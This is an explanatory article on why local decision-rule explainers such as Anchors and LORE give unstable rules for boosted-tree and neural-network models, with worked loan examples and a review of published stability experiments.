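# Why local decision-rule explanations of boosted trees and ReLU networks are unstable

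## Local decision rules and the ways they can be unstable

A local decision rule explains one prediction of a machine-learning model with a short list of conditions that the case meets. A lender might tell a refused applicant that the model refuses clerks who are 25 or younger and have an income of 900 or less. Such rules are often unstable for gradient-boosted trees and ReLU neural networks, two of the most common kinds of model for tabular data. Running the explanation software again, making a small correction to the applicant's details or routinely refitting the model can produce a different set of conditions, even when the model still refuses the applicant.

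### A refusal and the rule that explains it

Guidotti, Pedreschi and colleagues (2018), in *Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems*, illustrate their method, LORE, with an imaginary loan applicant who is 22, works as a clerk and has an income of 800. The model's output is "deny", and the rule is:

age ≤ 25 and job = clerk and income ≤ 900 → deny

The part before the arrow is a conjunction, so every condition has to hold, and for this applicant all three do. Each condition limits one feature to a range of values. The procedure that finds the rule is called the explainer and is separate from the model. LORE, for example, queries the model about invented applicants without using its internal structure.

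A rule can be true of the applicant and still explain very little. "Age ≤ 90 → deny" is true of this one. Two numbers show how much a rule is worth, and Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, the paper that introduced the other widely used rule explainer, define both. Write f for the model, x for the applicant, A for the rule and D for a distribution from which one draws comparison cases z. Then:

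- precision of A = the probability that f(z) = f(x), given that z satisfies A
- coverage of A = the probability that z satisfies A

Suppose that D is the lender's file of 10,000 past applications, that 400 of them meet all three conditions, and that the model outputs "deny" for 384 of those. The rule then has a precision of 384/400, or 0.96, and a coverage of 400/10,000, or 0.04. If we drop the conditions on age and job, perhaps 1,500 applications satisfy "income ≤ 900", and the model outputs "deny" for 1,290 of them. Coverage rises to 0.15 and precision falls to 0.86. Ribeiro and colleagues set a minimum precision, 0.95 in their examples, and prefer the rule with the largest coverage among those that meet it with high probability. The three-condition rule meets this minimum, but the income rule does not. *MAnchors* (2025), a later work on speeding up the search, uses the same criterion.

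Precision here compares the model's output for one case with its output for others. It doesn't measure whether the 384 people would have repaid their loans. It also depends on the distribution D. For tables, Ribeiro and colleagues draw comparison cases from a validation dataset, holding the rule's conditions fixed and taking the rest of the row from a real record. Guidotti and colleagues compute precision on the synthetic neighbours that an explainer generates around the applicant, and coverage on the set of real cases awaiting explanation. The same rule for the same model can therefore have two different precisions, so a precision figure means little unless the distribution is stated.

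### Rules and feature weights

Much of the research on unstable explanations concerns feature weights rather than rules. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, describe such an explanation as a vector with one real number per feature, which divides the credit for a prediction among the inputs. LIME computes these numbers by fitting a simple linear model to the complex model's outputs near the case being explained. SHAP uses Shapley values, a method from cooperative game theory for dividing a joint payoff. A rule either includes a feature, with a range attached, or leaves it out, and it doesn't assign the feature an amount of credit.

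Guidotti and colleagues give three explanations of the same prediction, class 0, for one borrower in the German credit dataset, a table of 1,000 people classed as good or bad creditors. LIME gives the loan's duration a weight of 0.11, meaning that with a longer loan, the prediction would on average have been 0.11 less in favour of class 0. The Anchors rule is "credit history = critical account and duration between 0 and 18 months". LORE's rule has four conditions: a credit amount above 836, owned housing, no other debtors and, again, a critical account in the credit history. Anyone can check whether another borrower falls under either rule, but LIME's weight doesn't specify which other borrowers it applies to. Ribeiro and colleagues call this defect unclear coverage.

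An explanation can stay recognisably the same when a weight changes from 0.11 to 0.09, but a condition is either in a rule or not. Evidence about whether weights are stable therefore does not by itself show whether rules are.

### Boosted trees and ReLU networks

A decision tree puts a case through a series of threshold tests, such as "is income at most 900?", until the case arrives at a leaf, and the leaf holds a number. A gradient-boosted ensemble is a sum of many small trees of this kind:

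score(x) = T₁(x) + T₂(x) + … + Tₘ(x)

Training adds trees one at a time, each meant to correct the remaining errors of the sum so far. For a yes-or-no decision, the model's output depends on which side of a cut-off the score falls. With three trees, for example, the first might add 0.8 towards refusal if income is at most 900, the second might add 0.5 if age is at most 25, and the third might subtract 0.2 for clerks. The applicant meets all three conditions, so the score is 1.1, and with a cut-off at zero the output is "deny".

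Real ensembles are much larger. Ribeiro and colleagues explained a model of 400 boosted trees that predicts whether loans on the Lending Club website will go bad. One of their rules predicts "bad loan" for a FICO score (an American credit rating) of at most 649. Another rule, for a borrower in the middle range, needed two features and predicts "good loan" for a FICO score between 649 and 699 and a loan between $5,400 and $10,000. Short rules like these describe the model's behaviour on part of the input space and leave out most of what the 400 trees compute.

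A ReLU network works on numbers, so a category such as "clerk" typically enters as a 1 or a 0. Each unit in the first layer computes a weighted sum of the inputs and replaces the result with zero if it is negative. This cut-off is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(s) = max(0, s). The next layer does the same with the first layer's results, and a final weighted sum gives the score. For example, a unit might compute 2 − 0.001 × income − 0.04 × age. For the 22-year-old with an income of 800, the sum is 0.32, so the unit outputs 0.32. For a 30-year-old with an income of 1,200, the sum is −0.4, so the unit outputs zero. Training starts from random weights and adjusts them gradually, which is one reason why two networks fitted to the same data can have different weights.

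Neither boosted trees nor neural networks dominate on tabular data in 2026. *OmniTabBench* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) compared models at default settings on 1,815 datasets. The best of three boosted-tree packages came first on 31.6% of them, the best of three neural networks on 33.9%, and TabPFN, a foundation model pretrained on synthetic tables, on 34.5%. The plain ReLU network, with two hidden layers of 256 units, was not competitive, but a more carefully engineered network did much better. *Beyond IID* (2026), a benchmark of 142 datasets, found that foundation models matched or beat the other methods on tables of up to 100,000 training rows. Tuned boosted trees and conventional networks still led on larger tables and on data that required predictions for new groups, such as a hospital absent from the training data. Several of the researchers behind this benchmark work for a company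 that develops foundation models for tables, so at least the results favouring the older methods run against their interest.

### When the rule changes and the prediction does not

A rule should change when the predicted class changes. If the applicant's income rises to 1,000 and the model's output changes to "grant", the old rule can't explain the new prediction because it ended in "deny". The same is true when a refitted model approves someone its predecessor refused. An experiment that counts such cases as instability penalizes the explainer for correct behavior. The instability that needs explaining is a change in the rule while the predicted class stays the same, which can happen in three ways.

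Re-run instability means that the rule changes when the explainer runs again on the same applicant and model. LORE and Anchors both rely on random draws, so a first run might give the three-condition rule above and a second run only "age ≤ 25 and income ≤ 900". Guidotti and colleagues measured this by running each explainer ten times on the same case and comparing the features in the ten rules with the Jaccard coefficient, which is the number of features that two rules share divided by the number that appear in either. The two rules in our example share age and income out of age, income and job, so their coefficient is 2/3. The coefficient doesn't take thresholds into account, so "income ≤ 900" and "income ≤ 1,400" score 1, even though the difference would matter a lot to the applicant.

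Input instability is a change of rule when the applicant's data change slightly. LORE reads its rule off a small decision tree that imitates the model near the case, and the example tree in the LORE paper shows this instability. For a 25-year-old clerk with an income of 800, the rule for "deny" includes age ≤ 25 and income ≤ 900. When the clerk turns 26, the same tree still leads to "deny", but the rule becomes age > 25, income ≤ 1,500, job = clerk. One year's difference in age has reversed the age condition and raised the income limit by 600.

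Part of that change was unavoidable, because a rule has to be true of the case it explains and "age ≤ 25" is false of a 26-year-old. If an applicant's income goes from 800 to 810 instead, the original three conditions still hold, so an explainer that returns a different rule could have kept the original one. Studies of input instability would benefit from separating avoidable changes from unavoidable ones.

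Researchers have to decide how small a "slight" move must be in each study. *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?* (2024), which deals with feature weights on tabular data, considers inputs whose distance from the original is below a chosen limit ε. Setting this limit is awkward for a loan application because someone has to decide how many units of income count for as much as one year of age. The score can also change meaningfully while the class stays the same. An applicant who moves from a clear refusal to a borderline one is still refused, but Ribeiro and colleagues note that predictions near the boundary may need longer rules, so an extra condition in that case is not a fault in the explainer.

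Retraining instability is a change in the rule after someone refits the model on slightly different data or with another random seed. *On Minimizing the Impact of Dataset Shifts on Actionable Explanations* (Meyer, Ley et al., 2023) describes how this can harm people. A lender tells an applicant that a low salary was the main reason for the refusal, so the applicant tries to earn more. Meanwhile, the lender updates the model, and the main reason is now the credit score, so the higher salary is less likely to help. The paper's experiments measure feature weights on ReLU networks, but the harm would be the same with a rule.

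Unlike the other two kinds, this one involves a change in the model itself. The old rule may have been accurate for the old model and the new rule accurate for the new one, even if both models refuse the applicant. When a re-run produces a different rule, a change in the model can't explain the difference, because both rules describe the same function. In practice the kinds also occur together. If an explainer uses random draws, some of the difference between its rules before and after a refit would have appeared without any refit. Experiments on retraining and on nearby inputs therefore both need a re-run on the unchanged model as a baseline.

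### "Robustness" and "stability" in the literature

Researchers have not agreed on terms for these distinctions. Guidotti and colleagues use "stability" for agreement between repeated runs, and so does *A Comparative Analysis of DNN-based White-Box Explainable AI Methods in Network Security* (2025), which counts the features that three identical runs share. Meyer and colleagues note in a footnote that the literature is inconsistent, and they use "stability" when the model changes and "robustness" when it stays fixed. *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?* fits this division, using "robustness" for agreement between explanations of nearby inputs.

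A method with a high "stability" score may have passed only a test of repeated runs, but a reader who uses the word as Meyer and colleagues do will expect its rules to hold after the next model update. The terms re-run instability, input instability and retraining instability avoid this confusion because each names what varies.

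## How Anchors and LORE build a rule, and where chance enters

Anchors and LORE both generate random comparison cases and build a rule from the model's outputs for them, so a second run on the same applicant uses different cases. Anchors uses the cases to score a fixed list of possible conditions, while LORE fits a small decision tree to them. Chance therefore enters the two methods at different points, and a small correction to the applicant's details also affects them differently.

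### Bins and candidate conditions in Anchors

Before searching for a rule, Anchors divides each numerical feature into intervals called bins. Ribeiro and colleagues describe the search at length but not the binning, so the details have to come from software. Alibi, Seldon's library of explanation methods, includes a version of Anchors based on the code Ribeiro and colleagues released. By default, it places the bin edges at each feature's quartiles in the training data, so about a quarter of the records fall into each bin.

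Suppose the edges for income are 900, 1,400 and 2,200. Seldon's *Source code for alibi.explainers.anchors.anchor_tabular* turns each edge into one candidate condition, "at or below" or "above", whichever is true of the case. For the refused clerk with an income of 800, the candidates are "income ≤ 900", "income ≤ 1,400" and "income ≤ 2,200". For someone with an income of 1,000, the first becomes "income > 900" and the others stay the same. A categorical feature gives a single candidate, such as "job = clerk". A table with ten numerical and five categorical features therefore yields at most 35 candidate conditions. These can form about 34 billion combinations, many of them redundant, which is too many for any explainer to test.

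### How Anchors searches

The search has a formal goal. Among the rules A that are true of the case, Anchors looks for the one that solves

maximise coverage(A), subject to P(precision(A) ≥ τ) ≥ 1 − δ

Here τ is the precision threshold, 0.95 in the published examples, and δ is the accepted risk of error. The condition is probabilistic because the explainer can only estimate precision from samples.

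The search starts from the empty rule, which applies to everyone. In the first round, each candidate condition becomes a rule. The explainer estimates the precision of these rules, keeps the best few and extends each by one condition in the next round. This is a beam search, and the number of rules kept is the beam width. Among the rules that pass the precision threshold, the explainer keeps track of the one with the largest coverage so far. Adding a condition never increases coverage, so the search can discard every candidate that already covers less than this rule. The search ends when no candidates remain.

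To estimate the precision of "income ≤ 900 and job = clerk", the explainer needs cases that satisfy both conditions. Seldon's sampler picks a random training record and replaces its income and job with those of a record that meets both conditions. The result may be a clerk with an income of 700 and the age, debts and house of a retired surgeon. If the model outputs "deny" for this case, the case counts in favour of the rule. This breaks any link between the features in the rule and the rest of the row, so the estimate can differ from the share of real low-paid clerks whom the model denies.

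Sampling all candidates equally would waste queries on hopeless ones. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore treat the choice as a multi-armed bandit problem, which takes its name from slot machines: a gambler wants to find the machine that pays best in as few pulls as possible. Each candidate rule is a machine, and each pull is one query to the model, which pays 1 if the output matches the applicant's and 0 if it doesn't. They use an existing algorithm called KL-LUCB. After n samples with a share p of matches, the algorithm treats a value q as plausible for the true precision if

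n × KL(p, q) ≤ β, where KL(p, q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

KL(p, q) is zero when q equals p and grows as they move apart, so more samples narrow the range of plausible values. The ends of this range are the candidate's lower and upper bounds. The quantity β rises slowly with the number of candidates and the number of steps taken, which widens the range.

When the beam width is 1, the algorithm repeatedly samples two candidates: the current leader and the rival with the highest upper bound. It stops once the rival's upper bound is no more than a tolerance ε above the leader's lower bound. If A* is the candidate with the highest true precision, the rule A that the algorithm selects satisfies

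P(precision(A) ≥ precision(A*) − ε) ≥ 1 − δ

With a wider beam, the same procedure selects a set of rules, and the guarantee applies to the weakest rule in it. Ribeiro and colleagues set ε to 0.1, δ to 0.05 and the beam width to 10, and leave studying the effect of these settings to future work. Alibi's defaults are looser, with ε at 0.15, δ at 0.1 and a beam width of 1.

### Sampling error and the bandit's tolerance

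Suppose two candidates have true precisions of 0.95 and 0.94, and the explainer draws 100 samples for each. The standard error of the difference between the two estimates is

√(0.95 × 0.05/100 + 0.94 × 0.06/100) ≈ 0.032

This is about three times the true difference of 0.01, so the worse candidate looks better about 38% of the time, with ties broken at random. That falls to about 16% with 1,000 samples each and about 0.1% with 10,000.

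More samples can remove this kind of noise, but the number needed grows with the inverse square of the difference in precision between two candidates. Getting their order wrong only 1% of the time takes about 5,600 samples per candidate when the precisions differ by 0.01, and about 520,000 when they differ by 0.001. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that KL-LUCB can need very many samples to separate two candidates, and suggest raising the tolerance or capping the number of samples.

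The tolerance ε limits the computation the search needs by leaving small differences in precision unresolved. If the best candidate has a precision of 0.95 and ε is 0.1, any candidate with a precision of at least 0.85 satisfies the guarantee. The random estimates partly determine which of these candidates the algorithm selects. When several candidates score almost equally (a near-tie), the algorithm can select different rules in different runs even when it works as designed.

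The formula for β in Seldon's search code can be used to estimate how early the bandit can stop. With 35 candidates, the default tolerance and two leading candidates whose estimates are near 0.95 and 0.94, it can stop after roughly 300 to 400 samples of each. At that point the worse candidate still has the higher estimate in more than a quarter of runs. A user who wants fewer such errors has to lower the tolerance. Seldon's manual page, *anchor tabular*, calls this setting "tau", but τ in the original paper is the precision threshold. A user who sets tau to 0.95 to get more precise rules would make the bandit stop almost at once.

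A wrong choice does more damage with a narrow beam. With a beam width of 1, the explainer extends only the selected rule, and Ribeiro and colleagues note that a poor choice is then irreversible. With a width of 10, confusing the second and third candidates has no effect, because both survive to the next round. Errors matter only when they change which candidates make the top ten, but such an error may still remove the candidate that would have led to the winning rule.

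### The precision threshold and the choice by coverage

Chance also affects whether a rule passes the precision threshold. In the published procedure, the explainer keeps sampling until both bounds on a rule's precision are on the same side of 0.95. Seldon's code is less strict and passes a rule if its estimated precision is at least 0.95 and its lower bound is above 0.90. If the estimate is below 0.95, the code takes more samples only when the upper bound reaches 1.00. That doesn't happen in practice at the default settings, so the code rejects a rule with an estimate of 0.947 without sampling further.

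Suppose the estimate rests on 300 samples, so a rule needs at least 285 matches to pass. A rule with a true precision of 0.96 then passes in about 85% of runs, one with 0.95 in about 55%, and one with 0.94 in about 27%. If "income ≤ 900 and job = clerk" passes in one run, a search with beam width 1 stops there. If the same rule fails in the next run, the explainer adds a third condition, perhaps "age ≤ 25". The user then gets a longer rule, although the model and the applicant are the same.

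The threshold causes more accidental changes when more rules have a precision close to it. Ribeiro and colleagues measured the precision of their rules on test data that the search had not used. For a model of 400 boosted trees, the average was 96.2% on the Adult dataset, which contains census records labelled by income, and 94.8% on data about released prisoners. For a neural network with two layers of 50 units, the averages were 95.6% and 93.4%. Many rules therefore seem to lie near the 95% threshold, although precision may vary widely between rules. On the Lending Club loans, the averages were higher, at 99.3% for the trees and 96.7% for the network, so the threshold probably caused fewer accidental changes there.

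In the most extreme case, chance decides whether the explainer returns any conditions at all. Before searching for a rule, Seldon's code tests whether the empty rule, which has no conditions, is already precise enough. Suppose a fraud detector labels 98% of all transactions legitimate, including the one being explained. The code draws 100 random cases, and at the default settings the empty rule passes only if the detector labels at least 99 of them legitimate. This happens in about 40% of runs, and the explainer then returns no conditions. In the other 60%, it searches for a rule with at least one condition.

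Among the rules that pass, the code selects the one with the largest coverage, but coverage is also an estimate. The code draws 10,000 records at the start of each run and counts how many satisfy each rule. For a rule with a true coverage of 0.04, the standard error is about 0.002, so two rules with coverages of 0.040 and 0.041 can easily swap ranks between runs.

Longer rules are more exposed to chance, because each added condition is chosen by comparing noisy estimates. In one example from Ribeiro and colleagues, the model gave a person in the Adult dataset only a 0.57 probability of high income, and the resulting rule restricts nine of the person's twelve features. Rules for cases near the model's decision boundary may therefore be especially likely to change between runs.

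### What a small change to the input does in Anchors

In Seldon's code, changing an applicant's income from 800 to 810 leaves Anchors with exactly the same problem if the income stays in the same bin and the predicted class doesn't change. The code uses the applicant's data only to get the model's predicted class and to look up the bin of each numerical feature and the value of each categorical one. The candidate conditions follow from the bins and categories, and the sampled values come from the training data. Two applicants with the same bins, categories and predicted class therefore have the same candidates, with the same true precisions and coverages.

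The published definition has the same consequence, as long as the conditions use fixed bins. The applicant x appears in the precision formula only through f(x), and for tabular data, the comparison cases come from a validation dataset that doesn't depend on x.

So a small change to a numerical feature can affect the problem only by moving a value across a bin edge or by changing the prediction. If neither happens and the rule still changes, the cause is sampling noise, and the change is re-run instability even if an experiment records it as input instability. In that case, both applicants would get the same rule if the random draws were the same. Setting a seed once doesn't make the draws the same, because Seldon's code applies the seed when it creates the sampler, and a second explanation from the same sampler continues with new random numbers.

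A bin edge can turn a trivial difference into a different rule. Suppose an applicant has an income of 890 and the explainer returns

income ≤ 900 and job = clerk → deny

with a precision of 0.96. The applicant then corrects the income to 910. The condition "income ≤ 900" is now false, and the corresponding candidate is "income > 900". The nearest upper limit is 1,400. If the rule "income ≤ 1,400 and job = clerk" has a precision of only 0.91, it fails the threshold, and the explainer has to add something:

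income ≤ 1,400 and job = clerk and age ≤ 25 → deny

Correcting an income from 890 to 910 can change the rule because it crosses the edge at 900, even if the model's score hardly moves. The edge lies there because a quarter of past applicants had incomes of 900 or less. A correction from 910 to 1,390 crosses no edge, so if the prediction stays the same, the search problem is unchanged.

The chance of crossing a bin edge grows with the number of features. Quartile bins have three edges per feature, so if every value moves up by one percentile, each feature has about a 3% chance of crossing an edge. With ten independent numerical features, the chance that at least one crosses is about 26%. Many of these crossings will not change the rule, because it does not use the feature that crossed.

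Bins also limit what a rule can express, so the search may not find a valid one. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that a rule matching the case exactly is always valid, so a search that can use exact values is bound to find something. But even a rule that fixes every bin lets the values vary inside them, and the model may output "deny" in one part of a bin and "grant" in another. If no rule meets the precision threshold, Seldon's code issues a warning and returns the most precise rule it found. Finer bins can help, but they add edges for a small change to cross.

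### How LORE generates a neighbourhood

LORE's decision tree finds its own thresholds for numerical features instead of choosing from bins or a fixed list of candidate conditions. Guidotti and colleagues count this as an advantage over Anchors. The tree learns the thresholds from a neighbourhood of invented cases close to the applicant, 1,000 by default. A genetic algorithm, which imitates natural selection, generates these neighbours in two runs. One run aims for 500 neighbours that the model refuses, like the applicant, and the other for 500 that it accepts.

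Each run starts with 500 identical copies of the applicant and continues for ten generations. In each generation, the algorithm selects the cases with the highest scores, swaps feature values between some of them and replaces some values with random ones from the dataset. In the paper's illustration of a swap, a 25-year-old clerk and a 30-year-old with another job exchange two features, job and amount. A random replacement might then turn an age of 25 into 27. For the run that looks for refused neighbours, the score of a case z is

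fitness(z) = [1 if f(z) = f(x)] + (1 − d(x, z)) − [1 if z = x]

where d is a distance between 0 and 1 that combines mismatches in the categories with differences in the numbers. A refused neighbour at a distance of 0.1 scores 1 + 0.9 = 1.9. An accepted one at the same distance scores 0.9. An exact copy of the applicant scores 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, so the algorithm favours cases that are close to the applicant but not identical. For the other run, the first term rewards a different prediction instead.

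The neighbourhood depends on the applicant's exact values, because the initial copies contain them and the scoring measures every distance from them. Since income is not binned, changing it from 800 to 810 changes both the initial population and the scores. If many neighbours still have the original income of 800 and the nearest accepted ones have 1,000, a tree that puts its threshold halfway between them will use 900. With an original income of 810, the threshold would be 905.

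The accepted half of the neighbourhood can shift much further. The model might accept a similar applicant who either had a higher income or was older. The algorithm favours accepted cases close to the applicant, so the population tends to gather around whichever change is smaller. If the two changes are about the same size, a slight difference in the applicant's data, or just another set of random draws, can produce a neighbourhood where most accepted cases differ from the applicant in age rather than income. A tree trained on that neighbourhood is more likely to include age in the rule.

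### Why the tree can change its first split

LORE then fits a decision tree to the 1,000 neighbours, using the model's outputs as labels. The rule consists of the conditions on the path the applicant follows from the top of the tree to a leaf. On the German credit data, Guidotti and colleagues report an average tree depth of 4.3 and an average of 2.2 conditions per rule.

The rule describes this tree and only indirectly the model. Its conclusion is the tree's prediction, which can differ from the model's even for the applicant being explained. When it does, the rule explains an outcome that the model didn't produce. Averaged over support vector machines, neural networks and random forests, the two predictions agreed for 91.2% of explained cases on the Adult data, 92.5% on German credit and 94.2% on COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants. Random forests average separately trained trees.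 Boosted trees were not included, so these rates may not carry over to them.

The algorithm that builds the tree is greedy. It compares all possible first splits, takes the one that best separates "deny" from "grant", and repeats the process within each of the two resulting groups. It never revises an earlier split. LORE uses a version of C4.5, a standard algorithm that scores splits by their gain ratio. The gain ratio is the information gain (the reduction in uncertainty about the label) divided by a number that depends only on the sizes of the groups the split creates.

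Changing four of 1,000 neighbours can change the tree's first split. Suppose 500 neighbours are refused and 500 accepted. "Age ≤ 25" is true of 400 refused and 100 accepted neighbours, and "income ≤ 900" is true of 399 refused and 101 accepted ones. Each condition divides the neighbours into two groups of 500, so the divisor is 1 and the gain ratio equals the information gain. It is 0.278 for age and 0.274 for income, so the tree splits on age first. In a second run, two of the refused neighbours are now older than 25, and two of the accepted ones are now 25 or younger. The age condition is then true of 398 refused and 102 accepted neighbours. Its gain ratio falls to 0.270, below income's 0.274, so the tree splits on income first.

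Four neighbours out of 1,000 is well within ordinary random variation. If the 500 refused neighbours were independent draws, each with an 80% chance of being 25 or younger, the number aged 25 or younger would have a standard deviation of about 9. Neighbours from a genetic algorithm are not independent, because many descend from the same earlier cases, so the variation between runs could be even larger.

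Two trees with different first splits can still produce the same rule. If the applicant's path contains "age ≤ 25" and "income ≤ 900" in both trees, the order of these conditions doesn't change the rule. But all later splits depend on the group that the first one creates. Among neighbours aged 25 or younger, the best next split may be on whether the person is a clerk. Among those with an income of at most 900, it may be on whether the person is 30 or younger. The first tree then gives "age ≤ 25 and job = clerk", and the second gives "income ≤ 900 and age ≤ 30". The two first splits were almost equally good, yet the resulting rules share only one feature, age, and no threshold.

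Guidotti and colleagues offer some evidence that the tree smooths out differences between neighbourhoods. When they tried two other distance functions on the German credit data, the average results changed little. Agreement with the model on the explained case ranged from 93.8% to 96.6%, and the average rule had between 2.1 and 2.3 conditions. They attribute this to the tree-building step, which reduces individual cases to general patterns. But the averages would look the same if every applicant's rule had changed to another of similar length and quality, so they don't establish that any one applicant's rule stayed the same.

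Fixing the random seed ensures that Anchors gives the same rule to any two applicants with the same bins, categories and prediction, but it does not guarantee this for LORE. In LORE, a small change in income can alter which cases survive the early generations, so the same random swaps and replacements then apply to a different population. Comparing LORE's rules before and after a small change therefore requires repeated runs as a baseline, even with a fixed seed.

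## How much the rules change in experiments

Anchors often returns different rules when it is run repeatedly on the same case. In *Consistent Sufficient Explanations and Minimal Local Rules*, Amoukou and Brunel (2021) ran it 50 times per case on the COMPAS data about criminal defendants and got an average of seven different rules per case. How serious this is depends on how much the rules differ. Researchers measure that difference in several ways, which can give very different results.

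### Measures of change

The simplest measure is a count. If an explainer runs m times and returns the rules R₁, …, Rₘ, then

number of distinct rules = |{R₁, …, Rₘ}|

The result lies between 1 and m. "Income ≤ 900" and "income ≤ 901" count as two rules, just as two unrelated rules would. The count also doesn't reflect how often each rule appears, so a result of 2 after 50 runs can mean that 49 runs agreed or that only 25 did. The count tends to grow with the number of runs, so counts from 10 and 50 runs are hard to compare.

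Other measures compare two rules at a time. If F₁ and F₂ are the sets of features that the rules use, their Jaccard coefficient is |F₁ ∩ F₂| / |F₁ ∪ F₂|. The closely related Dice coefficient is

Dice = 2|F₁ ∩ F₂| / (|F₁| + |F₂|)

The Jaccard and Dice coefficients both run from 0 to 1 and rank pairs of rules in the same order, but Dice is higher except at 0 and 1. A Jaccard coefficient of 0.5 is a Dice coefficient of 0.67, so a reader comparing two papers needs to know which coefficient each paper used.

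Bobek and Nalepa (2023), in *Local Universal Explainer (LUX)*, also compare the cases that the rules cover. If D₁ and D₂ are the sets of cases in the dataset that satisfy the first and second rules, the overlap is |D₁ ∩ D₂| / |D₁ ∪ D₂|. This is the Jaccard coefficient again, applied to cases instead of features.

Neither coefficient measures directly how far a threshold has moved. Piaggesi, Guidotti and colleagues (2025), in *Explanations Go Linear*, therefore compare the bounds themselves. A condition such as "income ≤ 900" sets an upper bound on income and leaves the lower bound infinite. For two rules with bounds b and b′,

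closeness = (1/N) × Σ 1 / (1 + (b − b′)²)

where the sum runs over the bounds that both rules set, and N is the number of finite bounds. A bound that only one rule sets adds nothing to the sum. Piaggesi and colleagues first rescale numerical features to a standard deviation of 1, so two thresholds that lie one standard deviation apart contribute 1/2, and two that lie three apart contribute 1/10.

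To measure input instability, one also has to decide which nearby cases to look at. Piaggesi and colleagues take the nearest neighbours of a case that have the same predicted label and look for the largest change. If N_K(x) is the set of the K nearest such neighbours and s is the closeness of two rules, the score of a case is

robustness(x) = (1/20) × Σ (K = 1 to 20) min { s(R(x), R(z)) : z in N_K(x) }

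For each k from 1 to 20, they find the least similar rule among the k nearest neighbours, then average the 20 results.

A local Lipschitz estimate instead divides the change in the explanation by the change in the input:

L(x) = max { d(R(x), R(z)) / ‖x − z‖ : 0 < ‖x − z‖ ≤ ε }

Here d is a distance between explanations, for example 1 − s. The estimate suits feature weights, which can change gradually, but rules change abruptly. Suppose incomes have a standard deviation of 600 and the rule changes by d = 0.5 when income crosses a bin edge at 900. Comparing incomes of 890 and 910 gives an estimate of 0.5/0.033, or 15. Comparing 899 and 901 gives 150, although the change of rule is the same. The estimate grows without limit as the sampled pair gets closer to the edge. Piaggesi and colleagues use such a condition to train their own explainer, but not to score the rules.

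### Two rules with a similarity of 1, 0.375 or 0

Take the two rules from the LORE paper's example tree, for a clerk aged 25 and then 26:

age ≤ 25 and job = clerk and income ≤ 900 → deny

age > 25 and job = clerk and income ≤ 1,500 → deny

Both rules use age, job and income, so the Jaccard and Dice coefficients are 1. No applicant can satisfy both rules, so the overlap of the covered cases is 0.

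The closeness of the bounds lies between these extremes. The two rules set four different bounds in total, counting "job = clerk" as one. The job bounds are identical and contribute 1. Income has a standard deviation of 600, so the income limits are one standard deviation apart and contribute 0.5. One rule has an upper bound on age and the other a lower bound, so neither has a counterpart and each contributes 0. The closeness is 1.5/4, or 0.375.

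An auditor who wants to know which features affect refusals can reasonably treat these explanations as the same, but they are very different for an applicant who wants to know what income would be enough. Rules with different features can also apply to nearly the same people. If nearly all of a lender's low earners rented their homes and few others did, "income ≤ 900" and "housing = rented" would share no feature but cover almost the same people.

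Amoukou and Brunel publish two rules that Anchors produced for nearby points in an artificial dataset. Each rule has five conditions, and they share two features out of eight, so the Jaccard coefficient is 0.25 and the Dice coefficient is 0.4. One shared condition is identical and the other has moved by 1.07, so the closeness of the bounds, without any rescaling, is about 0.18. By all three measures, the change is large. But the points are close only on the two features that define the dataset's shape, where they differ by at most 0.05. They may be far apart on the other 100 features, and some of the first rule's conditions may be false for the second point.

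Five of the ten conditions in this pair involve features unrelated to the label. Across 1,000 cases from this dataset, the average Anchors rule had ten conditions, and 48% of the features that Anchors selected were irrelevant. A rule with so many irrelevant conditions can change a lot while its relevant conditions stay the same.

### Anchors with and without noise

The larger experiment by Amoukou and Brunel used three real datasets: COMPAS, the US health survey NHANESI, and Attrition, which is used to predict which employees will leave a company. For each dataset, they trained a random forest of 20 trees and selected 100 test cases. They made 50 copies of each case, added random noise to the features that they describe as too small to change the prediction, and ran Anchors on every copy to explain it.

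On average, Anchors gave 10 distinct rules per case on COMPAS, 6.83 on NHANESI and 14 on Attrition. Amoukou and Brunel's proposed method gave between 1.1 and 1.5. The figure of seven rules for unchanged cases comes from the same COMPAS experiment with the noise set to zero.

Re-run instability clearly accounts for a large part of the ten rules on COMPAS, since re-running the method on an unchanged input already gives seven. Without this baseline, all the variation would look like input instability. The difference of three rules doesn't measure the effect of the noise, because counts of distinct rules don't add up in this way. Amoukou and Brunel give no such baseline for NHANESI or Attrition.

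The size of the noise is also unclear. Its variance was 0.1, a standard deviation of 0.32, but Amoukou and Brunel don't state how they scaled the features. If age was in years, the noise typically moved it by about four months. Even that can affect Anchors when a bin edge is a whole number, because a 25-year-old satisfies "age ≤ 25" but a copy aged 25.3 does not. If the features had a standard deviation of 1, the noise was considerable, typically moving someone in the middle of a normally distributed feature by about 12 percentiles.

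The spreads reported next to the averages are too large to be standard deviations, which is how they are labelled. They are 76, 139 and 58 for the noisy cases and 70 for COMPAS without noise, but a count between 1 and 51 can't have a standard deviation much above 25. They are probably variances, since the caption of another table in the paper describes a column labelled "std" as the variance. The standard deviations would then be about 9, 12, 8 and 8, and the average of 10 rules on COMPAS would have a standard error of about 0.9.

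Even after this correction, the cases differ a lot. On NHANESI the standard deviation would be almost twice the average, so many cases must have had only a few distinct rules while others had dozens. Rule length may explain this, because longer rules are more affected by chance. Of 991 Anchors rules for NHANESI, 704 had a single condition and 35 had eight or more. On Attrition the average rule had 0.82 conditions, so some rules must have been empty, but the longest had more than 20. Few employees may therefore have had close to the average of 14 distinct rules.

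These results show that Anchors can be very unstable, but the counts come from a random forest of 20 trees and may not hold for boosted trees. The experiment also measures only whether rules differ, not how much, so the ten rules for a defendant may be ten unrelated explanations or one explanation with ten slightly different thresholds.

### Neighbouring cases in boosted trees

Piaggesi and colleagues trained boosted trees with three widely used packages, XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost, on 18 real datasets of 208 to 10,459 cases. They measured how robust the rules were with the worst-neighbour score defined above, on which 1 means that all 20 neighbours have the same rule as the case.

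LORE averaged 0.225 and Anchors 0.221. For comparison, Piaggesi and colleagues fitted a single decision tree to the model's outputs on the whole dataset and took every rule from that tree, which averaged 0.439. ILLUME, the explainer they propose, reached 0.505. Developers benefit when rival methods score low, but several of these researchers, including Guidotti, also created LORE.

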